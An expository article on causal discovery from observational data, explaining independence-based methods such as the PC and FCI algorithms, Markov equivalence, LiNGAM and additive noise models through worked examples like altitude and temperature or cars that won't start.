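# Inferring causal direction and temporal order from independence

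## What does it mean to infer direction from independence?

Causal discovery is the part of statistics that tries to work out from data which variables cause which. The usual method is an experiment, in which researchers change one variable, leave everything else alone, and watch whether the other responds. Often an experiment would be too expensive, unethical or physically impossible, and the only data available are values that people measured without interfering. Since about 1990, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have developed methods that try to infer from such data the direction of cause and effect, or the order in which things came about. Many of these methods look for an independence, an absence of statistical connection, that holds in one direction and fails in the other.

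Altitude and temperature are the standard example. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) uses the altitudes of 349 German weather stations, from sea level to 2,960 metres, and each station's mean temperature over 1961–1990. Higher places are colder, by roughly one degree Celsius per 100 metres according to the paper's rule of thumb. The correlation has the same value whichever variable comes first, but the causal relation runs only from altitude to temperature. Lifting a thermometer in a balloon lowers its reading, while heating a weather station doesn't change its altitude. Because the direction is already known, the example is a good test of whether one could find it from two unlabelled columns of numbers.

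### The basic terms

A small invented table is enough for the first few definitions. Suppose a country has 100 towns.

| | Cold | Warm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Low | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Dividing the four inner numbers by 100 gives the *joint distribution* of altitude and temperature, which is the probability of each combination of their values. Two variables are *independent* if knowing one does not change the probabilities of the other, in which case each joint probability is the product of the separate ones. Altitude and temperature are not independent, since independence would give 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18 for high, cold towns, and the table gives 0.30. Heating bills are also larger in high towns, but if altitude affects bills only through temperature, then among towns of equal temperature, bills are no larger in high towns than in low ones.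 Altitude and bills are then *conditionally independent* given temperature.

None of this mentions causes. For that one needs a *structural causal model*, a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. For the towns it could be

A = N_A,  T = f(A, N_T),

with the noise terms N_A and N_T independent of each other. The corresponding *causal graph* has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here A → T, and contains no cycles. An *intervention* replaces one equation and leaves the others as they were. Heating every town to 20 degrees replaces the second equation with T = 20, and the altitudes keep the distribution they had. X causes Y, in the definition that Mooij and colleagues use, if setting X to different values produces different distributions of Y.

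Setting a variable is different from observing it. *A Mathematical Introduction to Causality* (Forré and Mooij, 2025) describes a thermometer whose needle points up exactly when the sun is up. Someone who sees the needle pointing up can be certain that the sun is up, but pushing the needle up leaves the probability that the sun is up at one half.

Two conditions link graphs to data. The *Markov condition* requires every independence the graph implies to hold in the data distribution. For instance, the graph altitude → temperature → bills implies the conditional independence described above. *Faithfulness* is the converse, requiring the graph to imply every independence in the distribution, so that none arises by numerical coincidence. Forré and Mooij give an example where faithfulness fails. Let Y = X + noise and Z = Y − X + noise. X affects Z both directly and through Y, but the two effects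 cancel exactly, so Z is independent of X even though X is one of its causes. If the coefficient of X in the equation for Z were −0.9 instead of −1, Z would depend on X.

A feature of a model is *identifiable* if the full joint distribution and the stated assumptions determine it, so that unlimited data would settle it. In *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, Ni (2026) makes the role of the assumptions explicit by testing whether the feature is the same in every model that one is willing to consider and that produces the observed distribution. Ni's example has three variables, linear equations and Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. In terms of the towns, the graphs altitude → temperature → bills, altitude ← temperature → bills and altitude ← temperature ← bills all fit the same data, but raising a town changes its bills only in the first. A larger sample only improves the estimate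 of the distribution that all three graphs share. A graph in which both outer arrows point into the middle variable, called a collider, implies a different pattern of independence, which methods for several variables use to orient their first arrows.

Two variables can also be dependent when neither causes the other. Countries with more storks have more human births, and land area is the obvious common cause, or *confounder*. A mechanic who only sees cars that won't start will find that flat batteries and broken starters are related, but only because of which cars come in. Mooij and colleagues set such cases aside, along with feedback, and ask only whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Ruling out a confounder takes some argument even for the weather stations. Germany's mountains are in the south, so latitude could confound altitude and temperature, but that should make high places warmer, and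 they are colder in the data.

### Why two variables are the hard case

With two variables there is no third to condition on. The only independence available for testing is between the two themselves, and they are dependent. What remains is the joint distribution, and the rules of probability allow two ways of splitting it:

p(a, t) = p(a) p(t | a) = p(t) p(a | t).

Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017) pose the problem with this pair of factorisations in *Assumptions for Causal Inference*, a chapter of their textbook *Elements of Causal Inference*. In the invented table, the share of towns that are both high and cold is 0.30. This is the share of high towns times the share of those that are cold (0.40 × 0.75), and also the share of cold towns times the share of those that are high (0.45 × 2/3).

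Each factorisation yields a working causal model. The first model draws a town's altitude, then an independent random number U between 0 and 1, and makes a high town cold if U is below 0.75 and a low town cold if U is below 0.25. The second draws the temperature first, then an independent random number V between 0 and 1, and makes a cold town high if V is below 2/3 and a warm town high if V is below 2/11. Both models produce the joint distribution in the table. But if somebody raised every town to high ground, 75% of towns would be cold in the first model, while the second would leave the share at 45%.

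The same holds for variables with more than two categories. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf prove that any joint distribution of two real-valued variables has such a model. In one such model, the noise is uniform between 0 and 1, and for a given x and noise value n, the function returns the point below which a fraction n of the Y values lie among cases with that x. The names X and Y can be swapped, so a model always exists in both directions.

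Simplifying the equations to linear ones with Gaussian noise, the most common choice in economics and psychology, does not help infer direction. N(m, v) denotes a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance v. In an example from the same textbook, C has distribution N(0, 1) and E = 4C + N, where the noise N is independent of C and also has distribution N(0, 1). Then E has variance 16 + 1 = 17, and the covariance of C and E is 4.

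To turn the model round, predict C from E. The best linear prediction is (4/17)E, and the residual, what remains of C after subtracting it, is

M = C − (4/17)(4C + N) = (C − 4N)/17.

M has variance (1 + 16)/289 = 1/17. Its covariance with E = 4C + N is (4 − 4)/17 = 0, and since M and E are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means they are independent. So C = (4/17)E + M is a valid structural equation with M as its noise term.

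| | Model C → E | Model E → C |
|---|---|---|
| Equation for the effect | E = 4C + N | C = (4/17)E + M |
| Distribution of the cause | N(0, 1) | N(0, 17) |
| Distribution of the noise | N(0, 1) | N(0, 1/17) |
| Variance of C, variance of E, covariance | 1, 17, 4 | 1, 17, 4 |
| C in cases where E happens to be 2 | N(8/17, 1/17) | N(8/17, 1/17) |
| C after someone sets E to 2 | N(0, 1) | N(8/17, 1/17) |
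| E after someone sets C to 2 | N(8, 1) | N(0, 17) |

Means, variances and covariance completely determine a Gaussian joint distribution, so no amount of passive observation can distinguish the two columns. The columns differ measurably only in the last two rows, and measuring those differences requires an experiment.

In the calculation, zero covariance implied independence only because the variables were Gaussian, which suggests that direction can be inferred when they are not. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf show that, for continuous variables in a linear model, a reversed linear model with independent noise exists only if the cause and the noise are both Gaussian. If either is not Gaussian, the residual in the wrong direction is uncorrelated with the predictor but still depends on it.

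### What each method adds

Every method therefore needs an assumption to infer direction from independence. The assumption rules out enough models that the two directions are no longer interchangeable. The main families of methods differ in which models they rule out.

| Family | Assumption it adds | What then differs between directions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional independence, three or more variables | Markov condition and faithfulness | Some graphs imply independences that others do not |
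| Linear, non-Gaussian | Linear effect; cause or noise not Gaussian | The residual is independent of the predictor one way only |
| Additive noise | Effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise, outside special cases such as linear Gaussian | The same, for curved relationships |
| Variance restrictions | Noise terms of equal variance, or counts with a Poisson distribution given their causes | The effect has extra variance passed on from its cause |
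| Simple noise for categories | The noise has low entropy, roughly few likely values | One direction needs more complicated noise |
| Independence of cause and mechanism | The distribution of the cause carries no information about how it produces the effect | Read backwards, the two parts are informative about each other |
| Time reversal | Each value in a series depends on earlier ones plus independent noise, again outside the linear Gaussian case | The noise is independent only when the series runs forwards |
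| Factored sets | Independent factors determine every outcome, and no independence is a coincidence | One variable depends on a subset of the other's factors |

Some of these assumptions are fragile. Equal noise variances make the direction identifiable even in the linear Gaussian case, but Ni points out that rescaling a variable changes its noise variance without changing the causal graph. Switching altitude from metres to feet could therefore violate the assumption.

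Even if the data fit in one direction only, it does not follow that this direction is the causal one. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf count this gap among the deepest problems in the relation between probability and causality, and they describe their own argument for bridging it as closer to a metaphor than a proof. Suppose the distribution of the cause comes from a list of 10 possibilities and the mechanism from another list of 10, making 100 joint distributions. Factorising these backwards generally gives 100 distributions of the effect and 100 backward mechanisms, far too many for lists of 10. So if both parts of a joint distribution come from the short lists in one direction, that direction is more likely to be causal. The argument depends on the lists being well chosen. A list that happened to suit the backward mechanisms would favour the wrong direction, and one cannot tell from data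 on a single pair of variables whether that has happened.

### Cause, clock time and dependence order

"Direction" can refer to three different relations. X may *cause* Y, in the sense that setting X changes the distribution of Y. X may *precede* Y in clock time. Or Y may depend on every source of randomness that X depends on, plus at least one more. This last relation, *dependence order*, comes from Garrabrant (2021), who wanted to infer order without a list of variables chosen beforehand. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) simply calls it time, and *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) calls it structural time.

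In the simplest models, dependence order, causal order and temporal order agree. Altitude depends only on N_A, while temperature depends on both N_A and N_T, so altitude comes first in dependence order, and it is also the cause. More generally, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues prove that in the factored space they build from a causal graph, one of the graph's variables is strictly before another exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the first to the second. Physics also rules out causes that come later than their effects.

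Clock time can still differ from both causal direction and dependence order. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down brings no rain. The barometer doesn't come before the storm in dependence order either, because air pressure drives both and each has some randomness of its own (a sticky needle, a shift in the wind). The weather stations' altitudes and thirty-year averages carry no dates, so a method that correctly finds altitude → temperature has not shown when anything happened. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf credit the economist Herbert Simon with recognizing in 1953 that a time order can supply a useful asymmetry, but that the asymmetry is what matters. Dependence order constrains clock time only weakly. If the sources of randomness settle one after another, the earlier variable in dependence order is settled before the other or at the same moment.

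One variable can also come before another in dependence order without causing it. Suppose we toss two fair coins and record whether they match. The match depends on both coins and the first coin depends only on itself, so the first coin comes before the match in dependence order. But the chance of a match is one half whether someone sets the first coin to heads or tails, so the first coin does not cause the match under the interventional definition, and the two are independent in the data. If the second coin is instead biased to land heads 51% of the time, the chance of a match is 51% when the first coin is set to heads and 49% when it is set to tails. The first coin is then a cause of the match, although the dependence order has not changed. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same two coins to distinguish independence that comes from the structure of a process from independence that comes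 from its exact probabilities. However, they bias the first coin, which would leave it independent of the match, so the bias has to be on the second coin instead.

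## How much direction do conditional independences among several variables reveal?

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to infer direction from conditional independence decades before there were algorithms for it. In *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956, he looked for a statistical pattern among everyday events that would distinguish past from future, as rising entropy does for a gas. He started from the *common cause principle*: if two events A and B happen together more often than they would if they were independent, and neither causes the other, then an earlier event C caused both.

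The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) lists the four conditions that C has to meet:

p(A and B | C) = p(A | C) p(B | C)

p(A and B | not C) = p(A | not C) p(B | not C)

p(A | C) > p(A | not C)

p(B | C) > p(B | not C)

The first two conditions make A and B independent given whether C happened. The last two make each of them more likely when C happens. Reichenbach called such a trio a *conjunctive fork*. His example was a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 80% on those nights and 10% on the others. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. Both are ill on 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 7.3% of nights, whereas if their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on only 2.9%.

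A fork is open to the future if C comes before A and B, and no later event meets the same four conditions. Reichenbach claimed that the world contains many forks open to the future and few or none open to the past. He proposed to ground the direction from cause to effect in this difference.

Frank Arntzenius objected in 1990 that the difference disappears in classical mechanics, the theory Reichenbach was working with. In classical mechanics, the state of a system at one time fixes its state at every other time. If we follow all the states in which C occurs forward to a moment after A and B, the resulting states define a later event D. D occurs if and only if C did, so it meets the same four conditions. One can reply that the states in D have nothing in common except their origin, so D is not a real event. But, as the encyclopedia entry notes, statistical mechanics gives no principled reason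 to expect the states to be so unrelated in every case.

Elliott Sober raised a well-known objection to the principle itself. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen for centuries, for unrelated reasons. San Pedro's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* reprints Sober's figures for eight years. Both quantities are below their averages in the first four years and above them in the last four. Each is therefore above average with probability 1/2, and both are above average together with probability 1/2, instead of the 1/4 expected if they were independent. Yet there seems to be no common cause.

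The usual reply, which Kevin Hoover has made in detail, is that these fractions are not probabilities. Estimating a probability from a frequency normally requires independent draws from a stable distribution, but a high sea one year makes a high sea the next year likely. On this view, the figures show an association in a sample, while the principle is about probabilities. I find no fault in the reply's statistics, but it may exclude too much. An actor's illness also tends to last more than a day, so the reply might exclude the theatre troupe example too.

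Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, sees problems with attempts to explain away the counterexample and with attempts to show that it has no practical consequences. It does affect anyone who tests for independence, because two steadily rising series will look dependent whatever their causes.

### Chains, forks and colliders

Even if the principle holds, the independence pattern of a fork reveals little about direction, because other graphs produce it too. If X and Z are each linked to Y but not to each other, the Markov condition and faithfulness imply the following patterns.

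| | Graph | X and Z | X and Z once Y is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | X → Y → Z or X ← Y ← Z | dependent | independent |
| Fork | X ← Y → Z | dependent | independent |
| Collider | X → Y ← Z | independent | dependent |

The theatre troupe's numbers fit a chain as well as a fork. Suppose the leading lady falls ill first, with probability 17%, and her illness can taint the food. The food is tainted with probability 8/17 if she is ill and 2/83 if she is well. As before, the leading man falls ill with probability 80% if the food is tainted and 10% if it is not. Every combination of the three events then has the same probability as in the fork. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, point out that Bayes' rule always allows this conversion between chains and forks, but that the conversion does not extend to colliders.

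In the earlier example of the mechanic, failing to start is a collider. Suppose that of 1,000 cars on a winter morning, a tenth have a flat battery and a tenth have a broken starter, independently. A car with both faults never starts, a car with one fault fails to start 90% of the time, and a car with neither fails to start 10% of the time.

| | Cars | Won't start |
|---|---|---|
| Flat battery and broken starter | 10 | 10 |
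| Flat battery only | 90 | 81 |
| Broken starter only | 90 | 81 |
| Neither | 810 | 81 |
| Total | 1,000 | 253 |

Among all the cars, 10% have a flat battery, whether or not the starter works. Among the 253 that won't start, the battery is flat in 10 of the 91 with a broken starter (11%) and in 81 of the 162 with a working one (50%). When a car won't start and its starter works, the starter can't explain the failure, so a flat battery is more likely.

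This pattern determines the direction of both arrows. If either arrow pointed away from the failure to start, the three variables would form a chain or a fork, and flat batteries and broken starters would be dependent among all the cars. According to the encyclopedia entry, Reichenbach would have done better to use colliders than forks.

### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm applies this reasoning to any number of variables. It assumes the Markov condition, faithfulness and no hidden confounders. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) illustrates the algorithm on a graph with the same shape as the car example plus one more variable. Let B be a flat battery, S a broken starter, F a failure to start and L the driver arriving late. Drivers are late 80% of the time if the car fails to start and 10% if it starts, so the true graph is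 B → F ← S plus an arrow F → L.

The first stage finds the *skeleton*, the graph without its arrowheads. The algorithm links all four variables to each other, then removes a link whenever it finds that the two variables it joins are independent given some set of the others, which may be empty. B and S are independent with nothing held fixed, so it removes B – S. B and L are dependent overall, since 74% of drivers with a flat battery are late and 23% of the others. But whatever the state of the battery, 80% of drivers are late when the car fails to start and 10% are late when it starts. B and L are therefore independent given F, as are S and L, so the algorithm removes both of those links. Holding two variables fixed removes no more, so B – F, S – F and F – L remain.

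The algorithm next identifies colliders. When two unlinked variables share a neighbour, that neighbour is a collider between them if it was not in the set that made them independent. The set for B and S was empty, so F is a collider and the links become B → F ← S. The set for B and L was {F}, so F is not a collider between them, and the same goes for S and L.

The last stage uses these directions to orient the remaining links. An arrow L → F would make F a collider between B and L, which the previous stage ruled out, so the link must be F → L. A second rule orients a link if the opposite direction would create a cycle. Here the algorithm recovers the whole graph, including the direction of F → L, even though L is not a collider.

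All this assumes that the independence tests give correct answers. *Detecting Causal Relations in the Presence of Unmeasured Variables* (Spirtes, 2013), a 1991 conference paper that went online in 2013, reports simulations on sparse linear models with several thousand samples. Fewer than 2% of links were wrong, but the algorithm added about 20% of arrowheads in error.

### Which arrows stay undirected

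Even perfect tests of conditional independence would leave some links without a direction. Two graphs are *Markov equivalent* if they imply the same conditional independences. Verma and Pearl proved that two graphs without cycles are equivalent exactly when they have the same links and the same colliders between unlinked variables. The graphs equivalent to a given one form its *Markov equivalence class*. Conditional independences can determine a link's direction only if its arrow points the same way in every graph in the class.

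In the car example, without the starter data, we get B – F – L with no direction on either link, as with altitude, temperature and bills. Measuring S orients both links. An additional causal connection can make these directions impossible to recover. Suppose flat batteries also tend to wear out starters, so the true graph also has the arrow B → S. B and S are now linked, so F is no longer a collider between unlinked variables, and the class grows from one graph to eight. Each of the four links points one way in some of the eight graphs and the other way in the rest, so the algorithm returns no arrows.

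Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, used a computer to count the classes of graphs that imply the same conditional independences, for up to ten variables. The 543 possible graphs on four variables fall into 185 classes, 32% of which contain only one graph. With ten variables, the average class contains 3.7 graphs, and 28% of classes contain only one.

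Those averages are too encouraging, because most graphs on many variables are dense, while researchers usually expect real causal graphs to be sparse. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, prove that if the average number of neighbours per variable is fixed, the expected size of a class grows almost exponentially with the number of variables. Their proof relies on pairs in which one variable has no causes and is the only cause of the other. Reversing the arrow between them neither creates nor destroys a collider. If a graph has ten such pairs with no variable in common, they can be reversed in any combination, so its class contains at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 graphs.

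### Hidden confounders

The FCI (Fast Causal Inference) algorithm drops the assumption that there are no hidden confounders. It also begins by removing links, but then marks each end of each remaining link separately. An arrowhead at Y on the link between X and Y means Y does not cause X. A tail at X means X causes Y, perhaps through other variables. A circle means the end could be either an arrowhead or a tail.

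For the cars, FCI puts arrowheads at F on the links from B and S and leaves circles at the other ends. The arrowhead on the link from B means that a failure to start doesn't flatten the battery. The circle leaves open whether a flat battery stops the car, because a freezing night might flatten the battery and also stop the car, and the independences would be the same.

The arrow F → L still means that F causes L and that nothing confounds the two. Suppose snow both stopped engines and delayed drivers. Among cars that fail to start, those with a flat battery already have an explanation, so snow would be rarer among them and their drivers would be late less often. B and L would then be dependent given F, but in the data they are independent given F. Mani, Spirtes and Cooper (2012), in *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery*, call this four-variable arrangement a *Y structure*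 and explain that its lower arrow is causal and free of confounding, measured or hidden, while the two upper arrows show only that F causes neither B nor S.

Verma and Pearl based a "non-temporal definition of causation" on this difference. A *genuine cause* produces the effect in every model consistent with the data. A *potential cause* does so in some of these models, and none of them reverses the arrow. Failing to start is a genuine cause of being late, while a flat battery is only a potential cause of failing to start. As in Reichenbach's project, the definition does not use dates. The conditions for a genuine cause are easy to get wrong. Spirtes found a counterexample to a criterion that Pearl and Verma published in 1991, showing that it failed when a third measured variable was linked to both cause and effect.

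FCI can also detect a hidden common cause. One of Glymour and colleagues' examples fits the barometer and the storm. Suppose the data include needle wear, the barometer reading, storms and wind shifts, but not air pressure. Wear is independent of storms, so the reading is a collider between wear and storms. Wind shifts are independent of the reading, so the storm is a collider between wind shifts and the reading. FCI therefore puts an arrowhead at both ends of the link between reading and storm, meaning that neither causes the other and something unmeasured affects both.

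The first version of FCI left some circles that the independences could settle. According to *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026), later rules settled them. With correct independence tests and no selection bias, each remaining circle is a real ambiguity, with a tail in some graph in the class and an arrowhead in another, according to *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026).

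### Two variables, and where the variables come from

None of this helps with only two variables. X → Y and X ← Y have the same link and no colliders, so by Verma and Pearl's theorem they are in the same class. In the car example, the starter made it possible to orient the battery's link. To orient the link between altitude and temperature in this way, we would need to measure another influence on temperature that is independent of altitude. The amount of building around each weather station might work, provided mountain stations were as built-up as lowland ones.

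The methods also take the list of variables as given. Garrabrant argues that the conclusions depend heavily on this list, because the inference uses both the probabilities and a prior decision about how to divide the world into variables. On this view, a doctor who misidentifies a symptom may reason from a bad division.

In the car example, the arrows PC can recover depend on which variables describe the cars. Suppose we replace the starter column S with a column D that records whether exactly one of the two parts is faulty. This loses no information, because B and D together determine S. But D is 1 for 90% of cars with a flat battery and 10% of the others, so B and D are dependent, and they remain dependent whichever other variables are held fixed. PC now links B, D and F to each other and F to L. It finds no collider between unlinked variables, so it leaves all four links undirected, whereas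 it directed every link for the same 1,000 cars when the columns were B and S.

Garrabrant considers avoiding the choice of columns by including every column one could define. But any two of B, S and D determine the third, and such deterministic relations create independences that violate faithfulness.

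## How can additive noise show which of two variables is the cause?

Suppose one fair coin sets X to +1 or −1, a second sets a noise term E to +1 or −1, and Y = X + E. The four combinations of X and E are equally likely.

| X | E | Y | Y − X | X − Y/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The last two columns are residuals. The best prediction of Y from X is X itself, and the residual Y − X is +1 or −1 with equal probability whichever value X has. The best prediction of X from Y is Y/2, because the covariance is 1 and the variance of Y is 2. The residual X − Y/2 is uncorrelated with Y but still depends on Y, because it is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and +1 or −1 when Y is 0. So the residual is independent of the predictor only when the predictor is the cause.

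The residual depends on Y no matter which function of Y we use to predict X. If Y is 2, X must be +1, so the residual has only one possible value. If Y is 0, X has two possible values, and so does the residual.

In an *additive noise model*, the effect is a function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. The coins fit such a model from X to Y but not from Y to X. Most theory about these models concerns how generally that asymmetry holds.

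### Straight-line effects

*A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues, 2006) uses the asymmetry in a method called LiNGAM. The method assumes linear effects, no hidden confounders, and non-Gaussian noise terms with nonzero variance.

The method works because of the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. Take some independent random variables and form two weighted sums of them. If the two sums are independent of each other, every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums must be Gaussian. Ni applies this to the residual. Let Y = bX + E, with b not zero. The regression of X on Y has slope a = b·var(X) / (b²·var(X) + var(E)), and its residual is

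R = X − aY = (1 − ab)X − aE.

The product ab lies strictly between 0 and 1, so X and E both appear in R and in Y. R and Y can therefore be independent only if X and E are Gaussian. In the coin example, R is (X − E)/2, and X and E are not Gaussian, so R and Y are dependent.

When the variables have smooth densities, a few lines of calculus show why the Gaussian is the exception. Take b = 1 and equal variances, so that X = Y/2 + R and E = Y/2 − R. Write ξ and ν for the logarithms of the densities of X and E. The log-density of Y and R together is then

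ξ(Y/2 + R) + ν(Y/2 − R).

Y and R are independent only if their log joint density splits into a function of Y plus a function of R, which means that its mixed second derivative, (ξ″(X) − ν″(E))/2, is zero everywhere. X and E can vary separately, so ξ″ and ν″ must equal the same constant. A log-density with a constant second derivative is a parabola, so X and E are both Gaussian.

In the linear case, only the shapes of the distributions carry information about direction. Zhang and Hyvärinen (2016), in *Nonlinear Functional Causal Models for Distinguishing Cause from Effect*, point out that once both variables are scaled to unit variance, regressing either one on the other gives the same slope and explains the same share of the variance. Ni adds that when the noise is close to Gaussian, a finite sample may contain little information about direction, even if every assumption holds.

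LiNGAM also works with more than two variables. Its original version uses independent component analysis, which recovers the weights in mixtures of independent non-Gaussian sources, but not the order or scale of the sources. For X = E₁ and Y = bE₁ + E₂, the analysis finds one source in both variables and another in Y alone. X must be the cause because it contains only one source. This recovers the dependence order of the first section from data. *DirectLiNGAM* (Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues, 2011) replaced the component analysis with repeated regressions. Its algorithm finds a variable that is independent of the residuals when each of the other variables is regressed on it, puts that variable first, removes its contribution from the rest and repeats.

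With non-Gaussian noise, LiNGAM can therefore distinguish the three graphs for altitude, temperature and heating bills that all fit the same Gaussian data. It also doesn't require faithfulness, only that each direct effect is nonzero. In Forré and Mooij's example, two effects cancel, so any method that relies on conditional independence alone gets the wrong answer. The joint distribution still determines the graph if the noise terms are not Gaussian.

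### Curved effects

Assuming a linear relationship is a strong restriction. In *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008) allowed f to be any function in the model Y = f(X) + E. They found that curvature in f usually helps to identify which variable is the cause, even when the cause and the noise are both Gaussian.

Comparing slices of a scatter plot makes this visible. The distribution of Y has the same shape at every value of X, and only its position changes. The distribution of X at a fixed Y usually changes by more than a shift as Y changes. If Y = X² + E, a large Y means that X is near √Y or −√Y, and the gap between these two clusters grows with Y. If Y = X + X³ + E, X forms one cluster at each Y, but the cluster is narrower far from zero, where the curve is steeper.

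The general condition comes from the same kind of calculation as in the linear case. The forward model gives the joint log-density ξ(x) + ν(y − f(x)). Suppose there were also a backward model X = g(Y) + Ẽ, with Ẽ independent of Y. The joint log-density would then equal η(y) + ν̃(x − g(y)), where η and ν̃ are the log-densities of Y and Ẽ. Its second derivative in x is ν̃″, its mixed derivative is −g′(y)ν̃″, and the ratio of the two depends only on y. Working out the same ratio from the forward model shows that

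[ξ″ + ν″(f′)² − ν′f″] / (ν″f′)

must not change with x while y stays fixed. Setting its derivative in x to zero gives the equation that Hoyer and colleagues published:

ξ‴ = ξ″(f″/f′ − ν‴f′/ν″) − 2ν″f″f′ + ν′f‴ + ν′ν‴f″f′/ν″ − ν′(f″)²/f′.

Here ξ and f are functions of x, and ν is a function of y − f(x). Every reversible case must satisfy the equation wherever ν″f′ is not zero.

Such cases are rare because they satisfy a restrictive equation. Once the function, the noise distribution and one value of y are fixed, the equation gives the third derivative of ξ in terms of the second. The values of ξ, ξ′ and ξ″ at a single point then determine the whole distribution of the cause. The distributions that permit a backward model therefore lie in a three-dimensional space, while the space of all possible distributions is infinite-dimensional. This dimension count doesn't show that reversible cases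 are rare in practice, and they include the linear Gaussian model, the most common model in applied statistics.

If the cause and the noise are both Gaussian, ξ‴ and ν‴ are zero, and ν′ is a linear function of the noise. With x fixed, the noise still varies with y, so the terms in the equation that contain ν′ must sum to zero, which leaves ξ″f″/f′ = 2ν″f″f′. Wherever f curves, this would make (f′)² constant and f therefore straight, which is a contradiction. So a backward model exists only if f is a straight line.

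### The exceptions

Hoyer and colleagues also found a reversible case without Gaussian variables. It uses the Gumbel distribution, which often describes maxima, such as a river's highest level each year. Its density is exp(−x − e^(−x)). Let X and E both have this distribution and let Y = −X + E. The joint density is

exp(−y − 2x − e^(−x)(1 + e^(−y))).

The curve g(y) = log(1 + e^(−y)) predicts X from Y. The residual r = x − g(y) has the same density, exp(−2r − e^(−r)), at every value of y, so a backward model exists. LiNGAM could still infer the direction because it allows only straight lines and the backward model is curved, but a method that allows curves could not. Allowing more kinds of models makes the assumptions more realistic, but it also makes a fit in the wrong direction more likely.

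According to *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013), a backward model exists for the Gumbel family only if the slope matches the shapes of the two distributions. With a slope of −1.1 instead of −1, there would be no backward model.

Zhang and Hyvärinen (2012) list all the exceptions in *On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model*, a 2009 conference paper that went online in 2012. They prove that if the functions are smooth and the noise density is positive everywhere, every reversible case is one of five kinds. For additive noise, these are as follows.

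| Noise | Cause | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian | Straight line |
| Gumbel family: log-density c₁e^(c₂v) + c₃v + c₄ | Gumbel family | Straight line |
| Gumbel family | An exponential tail on at least one side | Rises or falls throughout, flattening at one end |
| Gumbel family | Density proportional to (c₁e^(c₂v) + c₃e^(c₄v))^(c₅) | Same |
| Density proportional to (c₁e^(c₂v) + c₃e^(c₄v))^(c₅) | Exponential tails on both sides | Same |

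If the noise is Gaussian and the function is curved, the causal direction is identifiable whatever the distribution of the cause. The direction is also identifiable if the function takes the same value at two different points, as X² does.

The requirement that densities be positive everywhere also matters. Suppose X is uniform on the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, f is 0 on the first interval and 2 on the second, and the noise is uniform between 0 and 1. The points then fill two squares, and swapping the axes leaves the picture unchanged. Hoyer and colleagues describe a case of this kind and note that smooth densities can produce it too.

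Even outside these exceptions, it is still an assumption that the direction that fits is the causal one, as discussed in the first section. Mooij and colleagues call this assumption empirical and do not quantify how likely it is to fail.

### When the noise is not additive

Additive noise has the same spread at every value of the cause, and many real relationships violate this. For example, abalone, a kind of shellfish, vary in length by different amounts at different ages. If X and E are positive and Y = X·E, the spread of Y is proportional to X.

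In a *location-scale model*, Y = f(X) + s(X)E with s(X) positive, so the cause can change the spread of the effect as well as its average. Ni credits Immer and colleagues with identifiability results for this model in 2023. A *post-nonlinear model*, Y = g(f(X) + E) with g invertible, distorts the sum after the noise is added. Zhang and Hyvärinen think of g as a sensor with a nonlinear response. The model includes Y = X·E, because log Y = log X + log E, which makes g the exponential function. The five exceptions in the table come from their analysis of this wider model. There, the distribution of the cause is measured after undoing any distortion in the backward direction.

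The post-nonlinear model's extra freedom makes it harder to estimate. In linear regression, wrongly assuming Gaussian noise still gives the right slope in large samples. In their 2016 chapter, Zhang and Hyvärinen warn that the same mistake can make the estimated post-nonlinear model wrong even with unlimited data, so one has to estimate the noise distribution too.

*Causal Discovery via Quantile Partial Effect* (Chen, Sun and Du, 2025) brings these models into one scheme. On a scatter plot of Y against X, we can draw a curve through the median of Y at each X, another through the tenth percentile, and so on. The *quantile partial effect* at a point is the slope of the percentile curve through that point, ∂Q(τ | x)/∂x, where Q(τ | x) is the value below which a fraction τ of the Y values lie at that x.

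| Model | Equation | Slope of the percentile curve at (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | Y = f(X) + E | f′(x), the same at every y |
| Location-scale | Y = f(X) + s(X)E | A straight-line function of y at each x |
| Multiplicative noise | Y = X·E | y/x |
| Post-nonlinear | Y = g(f(X) + E) | f′(x) times a fixed function of y |

Additive noise makes the percentile curves parallel. In the location-scale model, the curves fan out or draw together, and their slope at each x is linear in y. Chen and colleagues generalize both models. They fix k functions of y in advance and require the slope at each x to be a weighted sum of them. The additive model uses only the constant function (k = 1), and the location-scale model uses 1 and y (k = 2). If the requirement holds for Y given X but fails for X given Y, the observed distribution distinguishes the two variables.

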